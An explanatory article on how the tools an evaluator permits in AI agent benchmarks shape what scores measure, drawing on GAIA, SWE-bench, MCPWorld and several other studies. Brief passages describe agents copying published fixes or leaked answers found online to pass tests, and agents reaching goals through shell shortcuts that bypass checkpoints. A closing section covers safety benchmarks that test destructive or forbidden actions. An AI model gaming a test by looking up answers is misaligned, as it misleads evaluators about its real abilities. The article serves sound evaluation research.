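# How the Tools Allowed in an Agent Benchmark Shape What It Measures

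## What an agent benchmark is and where the tools come in

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can get done when it can act as well as write. The tasks range from repairing a bug in a software project to finding an obscure fact on the web. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until it answers or stops. The model itself only produces text, so another program has to carry out its actions. A tool is an operation the model can ask that program to perform, such as a web search or a file edit. Each request is a tool call, and the log of a run records every call.

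Whoever runs the benchmark also chooses which tools the agent may use, known as its permitted tool set. This set is often very small. The benchmark *LifeSearch* (2026) tested 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 203 research tasks from work and daily life. The agents could search the web, fetch web pages, and run code, so the results don't measure how well those models can use a calendar or a company's ticket system.

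### The agent loop

Suppose a task asks by what percentage a town grew between two censuses, and the agent has a web search and a Python interpreter. The model writes that it needs two population figures and requests a search. The program around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Those results contain the newer figure but not the older one, so the model requests a second search, which returns the older figure. The model then requests a Python run of one line of arithmetic, reads the output, and answers. The log shows three tool calls, two to search and one to Python.

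The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, which documents a widely available framework for testing models, describes this cycle as "reason, call a tool, observe the result, and repeat". Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write it as a rule for how the model's input grows. Slightly simplified, the rule is

H(i+1) = H(i) ‖ z(i) ‖ o(i)

where H(i) is everything in the model's input before step i, z(i) is what the model writes at that step (reasoning, messages and tool calls), o(i) is the results that come back, and ‖ means joining end to end. Unless some software trims the input, nothing drops out, and a long search result goes on taking up room at every later step.

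The loop can also run for a long time without making progress. Yuan and colleagues traced one configuration in which a Gemma model with its reasoning mode off spent 786 turns on a single data-analytics task. The model kept retrying file edits, though 95.4% of its 2,757 attempts on that benchmark failed.

### The parts an evaluation fixes

Besides the tasks, evaluators therefore have to choose the permitted tools, the harness, the limits on steps and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the scoring method. In one example from the Inspect guide, the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to find a string of text hidden on a Linux machine. The tools are a bash shell, which runs typed commands, and Python. The agent gets three attempts and 30 messages, and passes if the hidden string appears in the answer it submits.

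Limits can be far looser than that. Epoch AI runs models on 484 of the 500 real software issues in the coding benchmark *SWE-bench Verified*. A model may read and write up to 2 million fresh tokens and reread up to 20 million stored ones. If it exceeds either limit, it has to submit its work as it stands.

The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, runs the calls, manages the context and sets the limits. Many people call it a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness, which lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation harness as wrapping an agent and the agent harness as wrapping a model. From here on, "harness" on its own means the agent harness.

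Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven such harnesses, most of them for programming, and found that their tool lists differed widely. Mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python, gives the model only a bash shell, while Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, has 43 tools.

### General-purpose tools, typed tools and MCP

A general-purpose tool, such as Bash or a Python interpreter, can do many kinds of work. A model can use Bash to search a folder, download a file, edit a document or start a web server, and the log may list all of these actions as "bash". A typed tool, such as "send message" or "read spreadsheet", has one defined function and named arguments. The arguments of "send message" are the recipient and the text.

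Agents get many typed tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and under the MCP specification each tool has a name and a schema listing its arguments. The Google Maps server, an example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Context Protocol* documentation, has seven tools, including one that searches for places and one that fetches a place's details. An evaluator can give an agent all seven or only some.

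### A score belongs to a model, a tool set and a set of tasks

A benchmark score can be written as S(m, T, D), where m is the model, T is the set of permitted tools and D is the set of tasks. The harness, limits and scoring also affect the result, but the notation treats them as constant, so anyone comparing scores has to report any differences in them. A published score is the value of this function for one combination of model, tools and tasks, but readers usually treat it as a property of the model alone, as when they say a model "gets 70%".

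Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together, and Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, says the same of SWE-bench. The same D can be run with different harnesses. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, comes with its own agent, Terminus 2. The UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* implementation runs the tasks with a different agent, which has bash and Python tools, and the institute warns in its documentation that reasoning and tool use may differ from the original. A model's scores on the two versions therefore have the same m and D but different harnesses, and not necessarily the same T.

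T also has to include how each tool works, as well as its name. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents a search tool over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and changed only the retriever, the component that picks which documents come back. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a classic keyword-matching retriever, and 70.1% with a modern neural one. The tool was the same from the model's side, so a description that said only "web search" would leave out the cause of a 14-point difference.

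Two claims about short tool lists need separate evidence. The first is that a short list of general-purpose tools skews the record of tool use. If an agent has only search and Python, every call in the log goes to one of those two, whatever the model would have picked from a longer list, so each tool's share of the calls (its tool-use share) reflects the list as well as the model. The second is that scores obtained with different lists are hard to compare. If one laboratory reports S(m₁, T₁, D) and another reports S(m₂, T₂, D), the gap between the scores reflects differences in both the models and the tools, and the two effects cannot be separated using those scores alone.

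In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) use "tool-selection bias" to mean a model's tendency to favour one service over others for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. They offered seven models groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts from different providers, and found that the models' choices were far from even. This tendency is better called model tool preference, because "tool-selection bias" is also a convenient name for the distortion that comes from the evaluator's choice of tools. Model tool preference can only show up when the list of available tools contains at least two for the same job, and the evaluator decides what is on that list before the model chooses.

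### Why evaluators keep the list short

Web search also adds to the cost of running a benchmark, because most providers bill for it separately. *LifeSearch* took 7,308 runs (203 tasks, 12 agents, three runs per agent on each task), and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question.

Long tool lists also cause problems because the model has to read every tool's description before it starts. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. Models also pick the wrong tool more often when tools have similar names. These problems are now less serious, though. When Anthropic let its models look up tool descriptions as needed, accuracy on tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.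 These are Anthropic's internal figures for a feature it sells, on models from 2025, but they suggest that agents can cope with long tool lists.

Reproducibility only partly explains the short tool lists. The live web changes over time, and *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on past versions of websites, lists shifting content, outdated answers and anti-bot checks among the reasons to avoid it. Every further online service adds a similar dependency, and a real mailbox or calendar would also need resetting before each run. This can explain why evaluators leave such services out, but it hardly explains why they regularly include web search, which has the same problems. A Python interpreter in a closed container, by contrast, behaves much the same from one month to the next. Chen and colleagues built their fixed document collection specifically to avoid searching the live web.

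Some benchmarks also fix the tools so that every model is tested under the same conditions. The SWE-bench team runs every model through mini-SWE-agent with only a bash shell, to make an "apples-to-apples" comparison easier. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) follows the same principle with a single tool, a terminal session to which the model sends keystrokes. Its developers considered the vendors' own agents but found them poorly suited to comparing models, because some stop to ask a user for approval, Claude Code works only with Anthropic's models, and a laboratory may have designed its agent around the strengths and limits of its own models.

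A common minimal list of tools removes those differences, but it isn't necessarily neutral. A model whose training relied heavily on a dedicated file editor may lose more from having only a shell than a model that always worked in a shell. The details of the harness also matter, even when the tool stays the same. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its bash-only agent are not necessarily comparable, partly because version 1 read commands from the model's text and version 2 uses formal tool calls.

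The remaining reason is containment. Code written by a model is untrusted, so evaluators don't want it running on an office network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* documentation describes the usual remedy, which is to run shell commands and Python programs in an isolated environment. A shell is easy to isolate this way, but a tool that sends real email or spends real money has to be replaced with a simulated service, which the evaluator must build. Containment can also limit the tools more than intended. When the UK AI Security Institute surveyed existing sandboxes, it found that some could run Python securely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files, even though it is hard to predict which tools a model will need.

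### A default list: Inspect's standard tools

The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools* page lists the tools an evaluator can use without building any. Most of the computing tools are general-purpose: web search, bash, Python, a bash session that keeps its state between calls, a text editor, a desktop computer that the model operates through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and code execution on the model provider's own servers. Another group supports the agent's planning, with a to-do list, a memory directory, a tool for writing down a thought, packaged instructions known as skills, and tools for contacting the human operator. The page also lists read-only tools for looking through files.

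This list is longer than the ones above, and few evaluations would enable every tool on it. Still, it has no dedicated tool for a calendar, a spreadsheet or a customer database, and its dedicated tools can send messages only to the evaluation's operator. An agent might reach such services through the shell or the desktop, but only if the evaluator has installed them and allowed the connection. The desktop image comes with a browser, a code editor, a PDF reader, a paint program and a calculator.

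The defaults can also make comparisons between models misleading. If the evaluator names no outside search service, Inspect's web search tool uses the search built into each provider's models, so an OpenAI model searches with OpenAI's system and a Claude model with Anthropic's. T then differs between the two evaluations even though both list the same tool. An evaluator can avoid this by naming one outside service for every model. *LifeSearch* did the equivalent by using a single search service (Serper) and a single page reader (Jina Reader) behind its tools.

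## How tasks are written and filtered to fit the permitted tools

In practice, evaluators write and select tasks with certain tools in mind, so the tools T and the tasks D are not separate choices, even though the notation S(m, T, D) makes them look that way. A short tool list can therefore narrow a benchmark before any model runs. This can happen when people write the tasks, when later evaluators keep only the tasks their agents can attempt, and when evaluators withhold a tool to stop agents from looking up the answers.

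### Writing the GAIA questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced 466 questions for general AI assistants that researchers still use widely. One question asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website. Another comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food. GAIA doesn't prescribe any tools. The paper argues that benchmarks built around particular software interfaces risk measuring how well a model has learned those interfaces.

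The developers wrote the first questions themselves and gave them to paid annotators as examples. Each annotator wrote a new question from a reliable source, such as a Wikipedia page or an attached file, then answered it and recorded the steps, time and tools this took. The annotator of the clinical-trial question recorded eight steps, eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. If they disagreed with the original answer, the team repaired the question or dropped it.

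These records also determined the difficulty levels. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool, Level 2 questions combine several tools over roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. Questions that needed more steps and tools were less likely to pass the check for a single clear answer as written, with 75% of Level 1 candidates passing compared with 47% at Level 3.

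To show what the benchmark covers, the team sorted the annotators' tools into capabilities and counted the questions that called for each. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *GAIA*, give these counts:

| Capability | Questions | Share of 466 | Examples of tools the annotators listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 355 | 76% | Web browser, search engine |
| Coding | 154 | 33% | Python, calculator |
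| Multi-modality (images, audio, video) | 138 | 30% | Speech-to-text, image recognition |
| Reading various file types | 129 | 28% | PDF viewer, Excel |
| Nothing beyond a plain language model | 32 | 7% | Spell checker, translator |

The counts add up to more than 466 because many questions need more than one capability.

The chart describes how people solved the questions, and according to its caption, AI systems might proceed differently. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 without any tools answered some questions for which annotators had browsed the web, mostly by recalling the facts it needed. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested a team of specialized agents on GAIA, removing one agent at a time. Each removal cut performance by between 21% and 39%, so the annotators' lists were a fair guide on average. But the remaining agents sometimes found another way to answer a question.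 For example, without the agents that wrote and ran code, the file-reading agent read a program and worked out its output by reasoning.

The categories also become outdated as models change. Fourney and colleagues dropped multi-modality from their version of the chart because their main model could read images directly. A question that needed an image-recognition tool in 2023 could count as needing no tool a year later.

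GAIA's tasks require no action on a website beyond clicking, so the benchmark does not test posting a comment, uploading a file or booking a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left such tasks for future work because testing them on real websites without spamming anyone requires care. The scoring rules also exclude tasks whose result is a delivered message or an edited document, because every answer must be a number or a few words and must stay the same over time. Spreadsheets are the most common attachment, with 29 of 109 files, but the scoring can only check what an agent reads from them.

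Fitting tasks to the permitted tools makes search and Python look like a more complete toolset than they are. An agent without a messaging tool scores no lower on GAIA, because no question requires sending a message.

GAIA is now close to solved. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins scored 30.3% at Level 1, 9.7% at Level 2 and zero at Level 3, even though the researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question. Human annotators scored 92% overall. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a top score of 93.4% on the test questions, whose answers are private, from a June 2026 system that combines several models. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a best accuracy of 79.2%, for a different set of agents. The top system is about as good as the annotators at finding and working out short answers, but GAIA doesn't test whether it can carry out actions such as booking a meeting.

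### Text-only and search-only subsets

An agent that can't process images or sound will fail some GAIA questions, whatever its other abilities. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) used all 165 questions in the public validation set and gave its agents five tools: web search, a page reader, code execution, image analysis and audio parsing. Researchers whose agents have fewer tools often use only 103 of those questions. *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) calls its 103 questions text-only, while *TOOLSELF* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 103 as solvable with search and browsing alone.

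These are probably the same questions, but the two descriptions mean different things, because a text-only question can still need a long calculation. *ReThinker* (2026), which also uses 103 text-only questions, gives its agents a Python tool and lists web search plus a calculator as the main requirement at Level 2.

*ReThinker* also breaks the subset down by level. *Agent KB* (2025) gives the breakdown for the full validation set, so the two can be set side by side:

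| Level | Full validation set | Text-only subset | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 39 | 74% |
| 2 | 86 | 52 | 60% |
| 3 | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| All | 165 | 103 | 62% |

The filter excludes questions based on their type of input, but it removes more than half of the hardest ones, probably because a question that combines many tools is more likely to involve an image, a recording or an unusual file.

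The change in difficulty has only a small effect on scores, at least in *ReThinker*. With the OpenPangu-72B model, its agent scored 79.5%, 75.0% and 41.7% at the three levels, and 72.8% on the whole subset. Weighting the three scores by the full set's mix of levels lowers the total to 71.2%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent did about equally well at every level, so the total hardly changes.

The larger uncertainty is how an agent would do on the 62 questions left out. The full score is a weighted average:

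S(full) = (103 × S(subset) + 62 × S(rest)) / 165

Zhou and colleagues tested several agent systems on both sets. With the Qwen3-14B model, the multi-agent system OWL scored 36.9% on the subset and 29.2% on full GAIA, while a plain single agent scored 33.0% and 32.1%. OWL is ahead on the subset and behind on the full set, but the leads are only three or four points on small sets of questions, so chance could explain the reversal. If each system's two scores come from the same runs, the formula puts OWL at about 16% on the omitted questions and the plain agent at about 31%. Another system, AutoAgent, running on the smaller Qwen3-8B, scored higher on the full set (28.5%) than on the subset (25.0%). Because the gap between the two scores varies in both size and direction, no fixed correction can turn a subset score into a full one.

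Readers of published tables can miss which set of questions a score covers. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports scores on the 103 questions in the same main results table as scores on all 165, and marks the 103-question scores only with a dagger. Zhou and colleagues use separate columns, but four of the ten systems they list for the subset have no score on full GAIA.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, has a similar text-only subset. The filter removes 342 of the 2,500 questions (14%), leaving 2,158. *ReThinker* reports that mathematics makes up 45% of the remaining questions and engineering 3%, so nearly half of a text-only score depends on mathematics. *ReThinker* also describes the whole benchmark as 2,158 text-only questions, so readers could mistake the subset for the full exam.

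Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists scores on the text-only version of the exam separately because mixing the two versions leads to unfair comparisons. The four systems on both lists scored 1.5 to 6.3 points higher on the text-only version.

How much a text-only filter removes depends on the benchmark. About 64% of the 423 web-browsing questions in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) need something other than text, most often video (39% of all questions). A text-only version would keep only about 150 questions and leave out much of what the benchmark was designed to test.

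### Withholding search and paid data

Evaluators sometimes withhold a tool because it would let the agent look up the answers. The software issues in SWE-bench come from public projects, whose developers have already published the fixes. An agent with open web search could find and copy a fix, passing the tests without working out the repair, and its score would be a poor measure of its programming ability.

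The SWE-bench team's bash-only agent has no search tool, which makes the published fixes harder to reach, but it can still download web pages through the shell. To prevent this, evaluators have to cut off or restrict the container's internet connection as well as remove the search tool.

Even without search, a model may have seen the fix to an old public problem during training. GPT-4's results on GAIA without tools show that a model can answer from memory some questions that a person would have to look up. Withholding search therefore prevents a model from copying the fix during the test, but not from recalling it.

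A test without web access doesn't measure how well an agent looks up documentation, error messages and reports of similar bugs, which programmers do regularly. Even so, blocking access seems reasonable for SWE-bench, because the exact answer is online and the agent still has to read, change and test real code. It would make little sense for GAIA, because annotators used web browsing for 355 of the 466 questions.

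GAIA protected its answers in other ways. It told annotators to write questions whose answers did not appear online in plain text. It then searched for each question and checked the first page of results, which gave the answer to 7.4% of Level 1 questions and to none at Levels 2 and 3. It also kept the answers to 300 questions private.

This kind of protection can weaken over time for any question with a public answer. Hugging Face asks users not to repost GAIA's public validation set, and it has closed the leaderboard for that set as "no longer informative". Zoom warns that search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, along with blogs and papers about it, and that blocking one website is not enough to keep agents from finding the answers. A fixed document collection, like the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, is a useful compromise. The agent still has to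 search, and the evaluator can check the documents for leaked answers first, but the test leaves out the open web's changing pages and unreliable sources.

Evaluators have a different reason to leave out paid data services, such as financial databases and subscription archives of court decisions. As with web search, the fees add up over thousands of runs, and anyone who repeats the test must pay them too. Access can also change without warning. When Mialon and colleagues ran their 2023 tests, plugins often changed or disappeared, and ChatGPT's official search tool had been withdrawn for a time because it could get around paywalls.

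GAIA's developers recommended free sources to annotators, such as Wikipedia and a public archive of research papers. Using free sources keeps the test cheap and easy to repeat, but it favours questions that the public web can answer. A task based on a financial analyst's work with a paid market-data service would have to be rewritten to use public data or left out.

Withholding search can make a score more valid by stopping agents from copying answers. Leaving out a paid database usually has no such benefit, since the work would be done in the database, which seldom contains the benchmark's answers. Leaving it out saves the evaluator money but removes part of the job the benchmark is meant to represent. Where the licence allows it, giving agents a simple tool to query a saved extract of the data would keep more of that job in the test.

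## What web search and Python can and cannot replace

Leaving a tool off the list matters less if the agent can do the same job another way. A Python interpreter can often replace many typed tools, at least for reading and calculating. An agent without a spreadsheet reader can load the file with a standard library. It can also sort records or compare two documents in a few lines of code, and query any web service that doesn't require a login. If the interpreter keeps its state between calls, the agent can in effect build its own tools by defining functions and reusing them later.

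Evaluators differ on whether to encourage this. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents separate tools for extracting text from documents, extracting data from Excel files and running code. It told agents not to read or parse files directly, probably to steer them towards the file tools. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a Linux desktop with a shell and advised it to download any PDF it needed to read in full, install a converter and read the resulting text.

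### The argument behind CodeAct

In CodeAct, an agent design from 2024, the model acts by writing a Python program instead of requesting one named tool with its arguments.

The main argument for this design is that code lets an agent combine many steps into one action. An agent looking for the cheapest of 20 flights, for example, can write one loop that fetches every price and prints the lowest, instead of requesting each price with a separate tool call and reading all 20 results before comparing them. The program can also store results, handle errors and follow different branches without going back to the model each time. Models have also been trained on far more Python than examples of any particular tool-call format.

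*DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao et al., 2026) compared CodeAct with ReAct, the ordinary loop of separate tool calls, on five tool-use benchmarks. Both designs had the tools each task needed. With each of two 32-billion-parameter models, CodeAct scored 1 to 12 points higher than ReAct on four benchmarks and 3 to 4 points lower on the fifth.

These are older models, and the comparison concerns how an agent calls its tools, since CodeAct's programs could still call the benchmark's tools. The results give some support to combining tools through code, but they don't show that code can replace the tools.

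### Where code stops being a substitute

Code can often reproduce what a typed tool does, but not the access that comes with it. A calendar tool usually connects to an account that someone has already set up. A Python program can send the same request, but the calendar service will reject it without the login. Subscription databases also require a login. If the container has no internet connection, Python can't reach even open services and can only calculate and work on local files. An evaluator can remove these limits by supplying passwords and network access, but this changes the permitted tool set T even if the published list still shows "Python".

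Graphical programs are another limit. A shell can edit a program's settings file or run its command-line version, if one exists, but some functions are available only on the screen. Yan and colleagues tested 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including the video recorder OBS Studio and the map editor QGIS. An agent completed 70.7% of the tasks with a shell and control of the screen, and 53.2% with a shell and typed tools for each program but no control of the screen. (The paper's main text describes the second set-up as typed tools only, but its appendix lists the same score as "Bash-enabled".) In 48% of the failures without screen control, the typed tools lacked a function that the task required, and the shell did not provide a substitute.

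Python can open an audio or video file and cut it into pieces, but transcribing speech requires a speech-recognition model. An agent might be able to download one if it has a network connection and enough computing power. Otherwise it can use the recording only if its language model accepts audio directly. Xi and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying separate tools for transcribing audio, describing images and answering questions about video.

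An agent may need permission, as well as the technical means, to change other people's systems. Several tasks in MCPWorld require the agent to send messages or invite a new member in the chat program Zulip. Code could do this through Zulip's programming interface if it had an account. MCPWorld could include such tasks because it ran the software in a test environment, where no real person would receive the messages.

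### One task with three tool sets

One of Xi and colleagues' tasks shows how the tool set changes what an evaluation tests. The agent has to collect all the annual figures for China's GDP in US dollars, build an ARIMA model, forecast GDP for 2023 and calculate the forecast error. ARIMA is a family of statistical models that predict a series from its own past. One simple version is

y(t) − y(t−1) = c + φ[y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + e(t)

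where y(t) is GDP in year t, c is a constant, φ sets how much of the previous year's change carries over, and e(t) is the part that the model does not predict. The agent estimates c and φ from the data up to 2022. Its forecast for 2023 is y(2022) + c + φ[y(2022) − y(2021)], and the error is the actual figure for 2023 minus the forecast.

An agent with only search has to find a page that lists more than sixty annual values, but some search tools return only short extracts. It then has to estimate c and φ by writing out the arithmetic, which is long and easy to get wrong. It might instead find a published forecast and report that forecast's error, which is not the task.

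With search and Python, the agent can look up how the World Bank's open data service works and write code to download the series. If the container has no internet connection, the agent has to copy the values from the search results into its code, and one mistyped figure would change the forecast.

With a World Bank data tool, an agent doesn't have to find a source or write download code. It still has to choose the right country and indicator. For example, the World Bank publishes GDP in current dollars, in constant dollars and adjusted for purchasing power.

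| Step | Search only | Search and Python | World Bank tool and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the GDP series | Tests finding and reading a source; bypasses typed arguments | Tests finding a source and writing code to download the data; bypasses typed arguments | Tests choosing the country and indicator; bypasses finding a source |
| Fit the model | Tests long written arithmetic; bypasses programming | Tests statistics and programming; bypasses written arithmetic | Tests statistics and programming; bypasses written arithmetic |
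| Report the error | Tests subtraction and use of the correct 2023 figure | Tests keeping 2023 out of the fitted data; bypasses written arithmetic | Tests keeping 2023 out of the fitted data; bypasses written arithmetic |

A benchmark that checks only the final number would score all three runs the same way, although a wrong answer could come from poor arithmetic in the first, a bad download in the second and the wrong indicator in the third. The task also doesn't specify the exact form of the ARIMA model, so two competent agents could report different error values.

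Xi and colleagues tested how much agents improve when they are given the required tools for tasks that normally make them find an online service themselves. GPT-5's score rose from 46.8% to 53.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.9% to 33.3%. The benchmark has only 57 tasks of this kind, so each gain amounts to about four tasks. GPT-5 still failed almost half the time with the tools supplied.

### Web search against specialist tools

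*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with specialist tools on a larger scale. Its 621 tasks cover medicine and biology, finance, maps, video, and the web, with a sixth group that combines several of these domains. The 77 specialist tools come from seven MCP servers. In one task, the agent has to identify a clinical trial of a bacterial skin treatment from clues that include a study site north of a certain motorway in Chicago, so it needs both a trial register and a map.

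Du and colleagues first tested 14 models with web search alone. GPT-5 scored highest, with 38.2% of its answers correct, and Llama 4 Scout lowest, with 4.8%. These scores are low partly because the team tried each draft question on an agent with only web search and had the question rewritten until that agent failed. The results therefore can't show how often web search falls short in ordinary research. GPT-5 also passed 67.5% of the checks on parts of the answers, so it often found some of the facts without reaching the full answer.

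The team then gave two of the models the specialist tools:

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5, web search | GPT-5, specialist tools | GLM-4.5, web search | GLM-4.5, specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 135 | 32.6% | 40.0% | 24.4% | 30.4% |
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 53.1% | 43.4% | 27.7% | 34.9% |
| Video | 100 | 36.0% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Web | 100 | 29.0% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
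| Finance | 100 | 41.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Several domains | 103 | 41.8% | 39.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| All | 621 | 38.2% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

The overall scores barely changed, but scores in individual domains changed more. Both models improved on maps, where the tools can answer spatial questions that web pages seldom cover. GPT-5 gained 10 points on video and lost 11 on finance. With about 100 tasks in each domain, chance could explain part of any of these changes.

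Du and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by how they use tools, not by whether they have them, but the experiment's design makes this hard to establish. For tasks in a single domain, the agent received only that domain's tools, which replaced general web search instead of adding to it. GPT-5's lower scores in finance and medicine could therefore come from losing search as much as from misusing the new tools.

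The tasks that combine domains are a better test, because the agents had all the tools for them. Both models scored two points lower than with search alone, a difference of about two tasks, so the many extra tools brought no visible benefit. The experiment didn't test search and Python together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on maps and video an agent could have achieved with code.

### Taking the shell away

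Yan and colleagues also ran the MCPWorld tasks without the shell. The removal cost the agent between 4 and 10 points, depending on its other tools:

| Other tools | All tasks, with shell | All tasks, no shell | Hard tasks, with shell | Hard tasks, no shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | 70.7% | 67.0% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Typed tools for each program | 53.2% | 43.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Both | 75.1% | 65.5% | 51.1% | 28.9% |

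The typed tools helped only when the agent also had a shell. Adding them to screen control raised the success rate by 4.5 points with the shell and lowered it by 1.5 points without it. On the 45 hard tasks, they raised it by 16 points with the shell and lowered it by 4 without it. An evaluator therefore can't adjust a score by a fixed amount for each tool, because a tool's effect depends on which other tools the agent has.

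The shell may not be the only cause of the difference. According to the appendix's list of settings, the comparison also removed the file editor and changed the instructions to the model, although the appendix describes it as removing only the shell. The experiment also covers only one model, from early 2025.

The shell also affected how agents reached their goals. Most MCPWorld tasks have checkpoints, which are intermediate steps that the software detects inside the program. When the agent had typed tools and a shell but no control of the screen, its success rate and its rate of completed checkpoints diverged. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the agent using the shell to reach the goal while skipping some checkpoints. For example, an agent might change a font size by writing to the settings file without opening the editor's settings screen.

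Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. A user who wants a larger font gets one either way, and Yan and colleagues deliberately allowed shortcuts. But in a test of whether agents can operate a particular program, an agent could pass by taking a shortcut, even if it lacked that skill, and partial credit based on checkpoints would underrate an agent that did the job efficiently.

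### Abilities that two tools leave untested

An agent with only web search and Python doesn't have to look through a catalogue of tools and is unlikely to confuse one tool with another. It also rarely has to fill in typed arguments, because search takes a query and the interpreter takes a program. If the agent gets an account number wrong, the mistake is in the code rather than in a field the evaluator can check.

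Du and colleagues found that agents make these mistakes when they have the opportunity. The study's 15 medical tools have 68 arguments in total, and agents made more faulty calls with them than in domains with simpler tools. The 29 finance tools have only 16 arguments, and the more common problem with them was choosing the wrong tool.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tests 24 models on 750 tasks that use 121 MCP servers. Some tasks offer tools with the same name on different servers, or put a destructive tool next to the correct one. A task can also list forbidden effects, such as writing to the wrong target, and an agent that causes any of them fails the run. This makes it possible to test whether an agent stays within its permissions. A benchmark that gives the agent search and Python in a sealed container cannot test this, because the agent has no way to exceed its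 permissions.

Telling similar tools apart was one of the easier demands. Counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded, models overall solved about 40% of the tasks with look-alike tools and about 14% of those that required choosing among servers and combining several steps. Using the right tool on the wrong server accounted for 1.5% of failures, invented or incorrect arguments for 18%, and never reaching a required tool for 32%. A two-tool benchmark probably loses more by leaving out typed arguments and the search for tools than by leaving out confusing names.

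### Supplying the tools or making the agent find them

In the main version of DynamicMCPBench, the agent receives the tools it needs along with some distractors. Kamiński and colleagues also ran 150 of the tasks with the full catalogue of 1,168 tools. A retriever compared each task's wording with the tool descriptions and passed the eight closest matches to the model. Four models' success rates fell by 16 to 23 percentage points, to between 21% and 31%.

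Most of that loss came from the retriever, which supplied every required tool for only 48% of the tasks. Across all settings, models succeeded in just one of 1,905 attempts at tasks for which the retriever had missed a required tool. MiniMax-M3's success rate fell by 20 points when it received the retriever's eight choices, but by only 8 points, from 44% to 36%, when it received all 1,168 tool descriptions at once. As in BrowseComp-Plus, the score reflects the retriever as well as the model.

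Li, Jiao and colleagues built DeepAgent, an agent that can search for tools as it works. Using a 32-billion-parameter model, it did worse on all five tool-use benchmarks when it had to find the tools itself, but the drop varied widely. Its success rate fell from 69% to 64% on ToolBench, which has more than 16,000 tools, and from 89% to 55% on a set of film-database tasks with only 54 tools.

The size of the catalogue therefore can't be the whole explanation. A very large catalogue may contain several tools that can do the same job, so missing the expected one matters less. That would explain why DeepAgent's success rate on ToolBench hardly changed even though its path score, which rates the tool calls along the way, fell from 78.6% to 37.2%.

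DeepAgent also scored higher when it looked for tools as the need arose than when it received a single selection at the start, averaging 52.6% versus 42.0% on four of the benchmarks. A model often can't tell which tools it needs until it has seen some results.

An agent with general-purpose tools can face a similar challenge if the tasks are designed to pose it. Xi and colleagues give agents a browser, a code tool and the open internet, and some of their tasks require finding a suitable online service. Those tasks test whether an agent can discover a resource, but not whether it can choose from a fixed catalogue. A benchmark whose questions need only ordinary web pages and arithmetic tests neither ability.

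### The capability envelope in safety tests

The permitted tools also limit which harmful actions a safety test can detect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability envelope" for the abilities an evaluation grants an agent. Of the 40 safety benchmarks they classified, 26 give the agent a fixed set of tools, seven give it open-ended tools such as a shell, six add planning with lasting memory, and one allows only text. The paper warns that a model that behaves safely when limited to text may behave unsafely once it has tools.

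If an agent's tools can't complete a harmful action, the recorded frequency of that action is zero for every model, including models that would have taken it. An agent with web search and a sealed Python container can't pay the wrong supplier or delete a customer's records, so the absence of these errors is not evidence of good judgement.

This gap covers ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate misuse. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, when an agent with a harmless goal causes damage while carrying out its plan, the most common reason is a wrong argument in a tool call, such as the wrong recipient for an email. A test without an email tool can't show whether an agent would make that mistake.

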